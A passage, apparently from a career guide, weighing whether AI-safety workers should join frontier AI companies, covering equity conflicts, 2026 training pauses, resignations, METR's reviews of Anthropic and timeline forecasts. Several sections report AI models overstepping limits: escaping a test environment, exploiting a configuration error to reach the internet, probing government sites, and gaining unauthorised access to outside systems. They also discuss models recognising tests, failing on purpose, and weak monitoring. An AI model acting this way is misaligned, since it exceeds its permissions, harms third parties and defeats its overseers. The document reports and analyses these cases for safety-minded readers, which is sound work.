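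Apart from the headcount, these numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured what a month is worth. Individuals also differ widely from the average. An engineer who works on containing models probably adds less than two and a half hours, while someone who invents a technique comparable to training on human feedback could add weeks. Anyone whose work only makes models more capable adds to the risk without offsetting any of it.

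80,000 Hours gives two reasons why speed might do less harm than this. If companies slow down now while the world keeps building chips, progress could be more sudden later, leaving less time to react. And a careful company that stays ahead might prevent a careless one from setting the norms. The second reason applies only for someone who trusts a particular company, and an employee of that company is badly placed to judge whether it deserves that trust.

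Safety staff also lend their employer credibility. A politician who hears that a company has hired well-known alignment researchers may assume that it has the danger under control. Carlsmith accepted that his move would send a signal like this, and he wrote partly to weaken it by saying how worried he was. An unknown engineer adds almost nothing to a company's reputation, so this objection applies mainly to well-known people, who can also do the most to correct a false impression if they are willing to.

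### Equity, colleagues and limits on speaking

AI companies usually pay partly in shares, and 80,000 Hours warns that pay often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. This leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. It can also make arguing for safety expensive. If an employee with $2 million in shares wins an argument for a delay that lowers the share price by 10%, they lose $200,000. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff can now use the share price to estimate such a loss.

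People who hold shares often say the money doesn't affect their judgement, and they may be right, but it is hard for them to tell. Promising to give the money away helps less than it seems, because a donor who wants to save lives still wants the shares to go up. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life, $2 million could save 400 people, which is a strong reason to hope the company does well. Taking more of the pay in cash, or selling shares as soon as the rules allow, would reduce the conflict more.

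Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for the time being. His stated reasons included donations, security, freedom and helping his family. He planned to live so that he could leave comfortably even if the shares lost their value. That is probably a realistic minimum for most people. The case for refusing shares is much stronger for someone who will judge whether a model is safe to release.

Colleagues may influence a person more than money does. Employees mostly believe in their company's decisions, or they would not have joined, so 80,000 Hours advises against relying on their account of the company. It thinks people who join are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. The events of 2026 support that, since many employees are still worried. Someone seems more likely to stay worried about AI in general but come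 to think that their own company's next model is fine. Good arguments can also cause this change, and the person may find it hard to tell whether the arguments or their colleagues persuaded them.

The companies also limit what current and former staff can say. Before May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with financial loss unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Carlini left Google DeepMind because getting approval to publish security research had become too difficult. He had kept publishing as much as before only by pushing past the rules.

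Carlini and Carlsmith both got better terms from Anthropic. Carlsmith needs approval only for writing about his work there, and can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Carlini admits he got special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Both were well known before they applied. A junior researcher should assume that the standard contract applies until offered better terms in writing.

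### Critics who say that nobody should join

80,000 Hours thinks a job at an AI company is the best option for some of its readers, but that other jobs at the same companies could be extremely harmful. Most of its guide dates from August 2024. 80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

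Some critics argue that people should never join. They say most company safety work either helps sell the next model or gives the company an excuse to keep going, while the hard problems of alignment stay unsolved. They doubt that a newcomer can steer a company against its commercial interests, since many who tried at OpenAI eventually left. They also doubt the value of joining to blow the whistle, because junior staff may never see the crucial information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces everyone. They don't consider joining a good way to learn either, because anyone good enough to get hired could already do useful research somewhere else.

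The last point is persuasive for researchers but less so for people in security, because experience defending a frontier model is hard to get elsewhere. The claim about steering is too strong, because OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Critics could reply that OpenAI released a better version within about two months and the race continued.

The main disagreement is over the value of safety work at a company. If current methods are bound to fail on superintelligent systems, they mostly help companies reach the dangerous point sooner, and the critics are right. If the methods have a fair chance of working, or of showing convincingly that the systems are unsafe, somebody has to develop them on the strongest models. Lindsey's remark about poor generalization slightly supports the critics, but it came from a company safety team, and outsiders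 would have found the problem much harder to discover.

### The moral objection to taking part

Some people also object to these roles for a reason that no forecast of consequences could answer. They think that even if their own work made the outcome slightly safer, it would be wrong to help build something that might kill everyone when almost none of the people at risk have agreed to it.

Carlsmith believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He still thinks it is permissible for at least some people to do safety work at these companies, but he presents this as a fairly strong intuition and does not claim to have proved it.

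Many people would think well of a doctor who treats prisoners in an unjust prison, and badly of a guard there, even a kind one, because the doctor's work does not make the prison better at holding people. Someone who monitors an AI company's models for dangerous behaviour might see themselves as the doctor. That is harder for someone who makes a model obey instructions more reliably, since that reliability is part of what the company sells.

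Another version of the objection is that AI companies need safety staff, so they might have to slow down if every worried researcher refused to work for them. Carlsmith replied to a similar argument, about whether Anthropic should drop out of the race, that some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does. That reply only partly answers this objection, because collective refusal would not stop those competitors but might still slow the companies that care about their reputation for safety.

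Someone who holds the moral objection can turn down the job even if it would do good, but anyone else still has to consider the consequences.

### What safety staff have managed to stop

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in 2026, so it is the best available test of how much safety concerns can influence decisions inside a company.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What followed |
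| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Misbehaviour that tests had missed | New tests |
| July | Frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Runs restarted one by one under tighter controls |
| Before 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the Astra model was very good at hacking | GPT-6 Astra launched by 11 September |
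| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed without live internet access |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' security concerns | GPT-6.2 Astra was public by early December |

The law did not require the company to make these costly pauses. The two training pauses total about 25 days. If a month's delay reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, as assumed earlier, delaying transformative AI by 25 days would achieve about 60 times as much as an average safety worker does. An employee responsible for a sixtieth of that delay would have matched the average worker. The true delay was probably shorter, because rivals kept going and OpenAI may have caught up afterwards.

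It is hard to know who was responsible for a safety decision at an AI company, and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. But OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while it was under pressure over earlier incidents. Without the meeting and that pressure, its leaders might have released the model anyway.

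The cause of the September training pause is less clear. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. In November, OpenAI gave a different account, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It said the pause began on 20 September, five days before the disclosure, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI announced the pause late. It is unknown whether employees asked for the pause, or whether executives would have agreed to it without the bad publicity.

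In August, OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. Its rules already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold, so the people who wrote that rule may deserve some of the credit, though they did not prevent the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. This evidence suggests that safety staff can often decide how a model is released, and sometimes when, but can rarely decide whether it is released at all.

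OpenAI has since made its process more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration in September. By November, according to EconoTimes, models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job.

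This gives safety staff more chances to object, and an objection in a required document is harder to ignore than one in a meeting. But the review could also become a formality. If it has never delayed a model, applicants have little reason for confidence in it, so they have good reason to ask how many models have failed.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In August it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet that summer its own models broke out of a testing environment, and it paused some evaluations afterwards. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and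 might slow down again "even when it costs us".

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many staff no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. Mills did not conduct a survey, so we can't tell what share of staff agree. But people who could block a dangerous model themselves would have less reason to take their fears to a reporter. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but the company is still developing new models.

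### What resignations achieve

In 2021, seven people left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. They gained far more influence than they could have had by staying, and added another competitor to the race. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported more departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026.

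The most visible resignation was Jacob Coxon's in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed and promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, which was new.

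Within three days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reported to have used a staff meeting to discuss pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the change of tone to warnings from former researchers, resignations and security incidents. OpenAI was also short of computing power that week and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have made a slowdown seem like less of a sacrifice. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these causes mattered. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) found that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that company leaders' calls for a slowdown then added to it.

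Coxon probably changed the public debate more in a day than most safety researchers do in years, but that is a poor reason to join a company in order to resign from it. Most resignations get little attention, and those that get more may do so because they are still unusual. People who leave also lose any say in the company's next decision, which matters most if their replacements would push less hard for safety. Staff can sometimes speak out without leaving, as those who publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs did.

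### Conditions to write down before accepting

A person should decide before signing the contract what would make them leave, because their views and finances may change after they join. Each condition should be something they could check. "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, since almost any single decision can be explained away.

For joining, someone might require all of these:

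- The hiring manager can name the team that will use the work, and a recent case where that team changed a model or delayed a run because of it.
- The job is still the one they applied for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for safety jobs.
- The contract lets them criticise the company after they leave, and the company has put in writing what they can publish.
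- They have enough savings to live for a year without the salary, and no plans that depend on shares they do not yet own.
- They would take the job even if they had no influence on the company's culture, which 80,000 Hours thinks should be a bonus and never the main reason.

And they might resign if any of these happened:

- Their manager moves them to work that mainly makes models more capable, and they cannot get back to safety work within three months.
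- Leaders overrule a safety review of a model that could cause mass deaths, and the reasons they give would not convince a well-informed friend outside the company.
- The company drops a commitment that was part of their reason for joining, as Anthropic did with its pledge to halt.
- The company stops them from publishing a safety finding for commercial reasons.
- After a year, they cannot name a safeguard, a decision or a result that would have been worse without them.

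Carlini joined for one year and planned to reconsider everything at the end. A fixed date is useful because people can otherwise stay without deciding to. It also helps to give a copy of the list to someone outside the industry and ask them to bring it up when the year is over.

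## Judging technical research outside the companies

Someone who turns down a job at an AI company can study its models from a non-profit or a university instead. They will usually have less computing power, and they will see unreleased models only if the company allows it. But their pay does not depend on how well the company does, so they are more credible than company staff on whether its safety claims are true.

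### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of unintended goals. It cited limits on what the models could do covertly, evidence that they were not severely misaligned, and safeguards that would probably contain the harm if they were.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material Anthropic left out of the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

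METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

It is easier to show that a model has limited ability than that it behaves well. If a model fails at a long hacking task a hundred times, it probably can't do the task, unless it is failing on purpose. Good behaviour in a hundred tests is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised the tests, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in the report. But an argument from limited ability gets weaker with every new model, so METR's agreement about July offers little reassurance about the models Anthropic is training now.

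The public can't check one of METR's reasons for doubting the safeguards. Examples that aren't in the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has since gained much more direct access to the evidence. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and desks, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

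On 5 November, METR published two reports based on this closer access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In that report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

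Anthropic cut a great deal from a review based on the most access, though it cut nothing from the one based on the least. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take more on trust than they did in October.

### Unwelcome findings and missed incidents

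METR has also published criticism of a company's risk assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) also updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An employee might have reached the same conclusion, but would probably have needed the company's permission to publish it.

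Preparing for an outside review can help a company find problems it has missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident and might eventually have done so without the review, but the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

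An outside group can also look at several competitors at once, which no employee of a single company could do. In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with each company's permission. In June, METR (2026) wrote that periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising than the current practice of assessing a single model when it is released. That seems right, especially if companies keep their strongest models for internal use.

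### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei has compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR has about 35 staff, and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared centre where some of those employees also have desks.

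The point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. In both of its autumn reviews of the risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR disagreed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Amodei may well mean it, but a legal right of access would be much more reassuring.

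The personal and financial ties are a weaker objection so far, because METR has published criticism despite them and has been open about both the ties and the redactions. The ties would matter more in a close case. Someone who wants to do this work should avoid adding to them, for instance by selling any shares in the companies they would review.

Even if METR is completely honest, it may be too small. The six people at Anthropic are already about a sixth of METR's staff, and other companies need checking too. In the May 2026 interview, Todd said that METR had about 30 projects that could be highly valuable, but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that pace, the list would take roughly four to seven and a half years to clear, and many of the projects would be out of date long before then. Todd offered this as a reason to donate, but Beth Barnes has said that METR is short of people,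 not money. If so, a good researcher would help it more than a donation.

Suppose METR completes six projects a year in order of importance. If one more person allows it to complete two more, those will be the seventh and eighth most important, which METR would have reached the following year anyway. Most of the benefit therefore comes from getting results sooner, which matters a lot when the models change every few months. A newcomer who needs close supervision might not add any projects, since the MATS interviews suggest that the field lacks supervisors.

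### Academics who stay outside

Universities are struggling instead to keep the people they already have. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for AI companies. They call the result a "Silicon Tower", in which a small group of insiders knows what the best models can do months before everyone else. They cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works. Chandar and Frazier argue that as professors and students leave, society loses the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

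A legislator who doubts a company's safety tests needs to ask someone who understands the tests and does not work for the company. Each professor who joins a company means one fewer such person and less teaching. Companies also train newcomers, for example through Anthropic's fellowship, but people who train at a company are probably more likely to work for one later.

The best argument for joining a company is that outsiders work with older models. Chandar and Frazier agree that company staff have models months ahead of the public's.

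How much a researcher needs access to the newest models depends on the research. A lawyer working out who should pay when an AI agent causes damage can do without it. An economist studying layoffs needs data on the models that employers actually use. But someone testing whether a model can deceive its monitors needs the newest one, because an older model's failure may not show that newer models would fail too. That researcher is probably better off at a company, or at one of the few outside groups with access like METR's.

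Outsiders also have little control over what companies adopt. A university group might invent and publish a much better monitor, and every company could ignore it because it slows their models down. Similarly, METR can tell Anthropic that its monitoring is weak but cannot make Anthropic improve it.

Governments can sometimes make companies adopt a safeguard, and advising governments often requires no access to unreleased models. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the example of American export controls on AI chips. The October 2022 rules restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with one specification changed just enough to fall below that threshold. An engineer could have spotted the loophole without using a frontier model.

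80,000 Hours thinks this work is often open to people with fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, because explaining a technical point clearly can matter more than being at the research frontier. But the pay gap with AI companies grows with seniority.

### What TasteVal tested

AI does a growing share of AI research, so a prospective researcher also has to ask which parts of the job will still need a person. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models the problems and tested them on the other two skills.

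They wrote eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model wrote and ran the code. A model therefore could not do well just by programming fast. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task with the same coding model and computing budget, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model used experimental computing twice as efficiently.

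On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It refused one task, so the efficiency ratio is based on seven. With so few tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 4.4.

The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months over the whole period. Recent models match an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but their ability to surpass it is improving much more slowly.

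The test probably overstates the models' research ability. Every task came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

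Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new component in the 540 final submissions they checked from the models. But they found none in the experts' submissions either, so this gives little reason to think people are safe from competition. A more useful caveat is that the experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, though they would in an ordinary job. Nobody has measured how much a good researcher adds to Opus 5.5.

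### Which tasks are left to people

Choosing a research question seems harder for AI than answering one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree 77% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

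Studies of other fields have found similar results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of these proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

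Two of these studies, *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste*, count agreement with human researchers as success. A model with better ideas than the researchers would therefore score badly. Researchers may also not be very good at judging research, given how often they disagree with one another.

The table below shows roughly what is left and for how long. The durations are guesses, and the best evidence for them is a related test in which Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments. If the trend continues, by about October 2030 models will have closed 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

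| Task | Who seems better in late 2026 | How long people might keep an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing experiments for a set problem with a clear score | AI | Already gone |
| Designing experiments when success is hard to measure | Unclear | Perhaps a year or two |
| Choosing which safety question to study | People | Perhaps two to four years |
| Deciding whether to trust a company's evidence, and answering for the verdict | People | As long as others want a person to be accountable |

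The final task should last longest because it depends on who judges as well as on skill. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Anthropic used Claude to look for break-ins by Claude in the 481 million transcripts. Claude may do both jobs well, but a misaligned model would have a reason to do them badly, so someone else has to check its work.

### What automation does to a researcher's value

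Suppose a researcher spends 80 hours of a project designing, coding and interpreting experiments, and 20 hours choosing the question and checking whether the answer can be trusted. If AI takes over the experiments, the researcher can handle five projects in the 100 hours that one used to take.

But each project also needs computing power. If AI lets each researcher complete five times as many projects, but lets the same chips support only 2.3 times as many, a field that used to need 100 researchers would need 46 (100 × 2.3 / 5). The other 54 would add little unless someone bought more chips or they were better at choosing questions than the people already doing it. Non-profits and universities would probably reach this limit before the companies did.

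Safety research may be slower to automate than research that makes models more capable. A score can show whether a training method is better, but Baig and colleagues point out that many safety questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive or what risks future systems will pose, have no such score. If that continues, human safety researchers will stay useful for longer than capabilities researchers, but they will also be trying to keep up with models that improve faster.

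This strengthens the case for a senior research post for someone who can already choose good questions and supervise others, because their judgement can now direct much more work. It weakens the case for a junior job that consists mainly of running other people's experiments. Unfortunately, most researchers learn to devise their own experiments by doing that kind of work.

For most newcomers, automation probably strengthens the case for policy more. A company can give an engineer's work to an AI agent without asking anyone, but a bill needs legislators to vote for it, and ministers will usually want a person to answer for the advice they take. But none of these tests covered policy work, and AI can already draft many of the briefings junior advisers write. A decision-maker's trust, which takes time to earn, is the more durable part of the job.

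A newcomer who still prefers research should ask each employer how soon they could choose their own research questions. If it would take four years, AI may be doing most of the job by then. A small outside group might let them choose much sooner. METR, for example, has about 30 projects waiting, though it mostly needs people who can run one without much help.

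## Using forecasts of transformative AI to time the choice

Some routes into the field take a year and others take six or more. The longer the route, the more likely it is that transformative AI arrives first and the training comes too late to be of much use. A simple rule allows for this. Take the good a plan would do if it paid off today, multiply it by the chance that it pays off in time, then adjust for how crowded the field will be by then:

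value of a plan = V × S(t) × N(t)

V is the payoff, and t is the number of years until it comes. S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. N(t) is the marginal value of the work in year t divided by its marginal value now. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example, one more worker does half as much good once the field has doubled. In a field that grows 20% a year, N(t) is 1/1.2^t, or 83% after one year and 33% after six. McAleese's headcounts grew faster, by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, though part of that increase came from a wider search.

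Suppose an early forecast gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within one year and a 70% chance within six, while a late forecast gives 1% and 10%.

| Forecast | Value kept by a one-year route | Value kept by a six-year route | How much larger the six-year payoff must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, ignoring growth in the field | 80% | 30% | 2.7 times |
| Early, field grows 20% a year | 67% | 10% | 6.6 times |
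| Late, ignoring growth in the field | 99% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Late, field grows 20% a year | 82% | 30% | 2.7 times |

Under the late forecast, nearly all of the penalty on the longer route comes from crowding, so even someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 has a reason to hurry. The penalty is smaller for people who train for a scarce role. If the field gains thousands of juniors but hardly any supervisors, someone who becomes a supervisor in six years could be more valuable at that point than they would be today.

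The rule treats the benefit as arriving all at once, which suits a book better than a career. For a career, counting years of work may be more natural. Suppose a person does the same amount of good every year from the end of their training until transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, four years from now, the one-year route gives them three years of work and the six-year route gives them none. If it arrives in 2046, the routes give them 19 and 14 years. Someone who thinks those two dates are equally likely can expect 11 years of work from the short route and 7 from the long one. The longer training is worth it only if it makes them at least 57% more productive.

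### What the forecasts of late 2026 predict

S(t) has to come from a forecast, and forecasts that sound alike often concern different events.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, has the most cautious recent figures. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel when most of them would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

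That definition is demanding. An AI system could double the pace of technological progress and still be worse at divorce law than a good lawyer, so transformative AI might arrive well before the panel agreed that AGI had. The panel also answered before the faster progress of the summer and autumn. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

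Individual forecasters have been much bolder. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects them to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

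Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

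| Who | Date of forecast | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
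| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, with no slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just over 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Automated AI research would probably come first, then AI that matches the best experts, then large changes in the economy. Kokotajlo could be right about when AI research will be automated, and the panel could also be right about when large economic changes, strictly defined, will happen. But forecasters also disagree about the same event. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to cause an intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

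Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI companies can keep making rapid progress with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects better AI systems to use the same stock far more efficiently, which would produce still better systems. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this loop would last long. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, because researchers can test whether an idea makes training more efficient without needing a deep theory of why.

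One reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that they saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel agreed that today's models lack learning abilities that most office jobs need, as he had argued for a year and a half. His answer is reasonable because the forecast starts with AI research, not office work, but it means a person's experience with AI in their own job is weak evidence about S(t) in either direction.

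Someone planning a career needs to identify the event after which their work would stop being useful. For a researcher who would mostly run experiments, that might be the automation of AI research. A minister's trusted adviser could stay useful for some time after that, so the same forecast can justify a longer plan in policy than in research.

Many of the earliest forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) states that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Someone who sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development substantially should therefore use later dates than Kokotajlo's, even if they trust his judgement completely.

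### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on how fast AI is speeding up its own development, though METR did not use it to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

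The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most to someone planning a career.

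In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the overall pace implies a much larger boost to individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the company uses that power. If only the efficiency part speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
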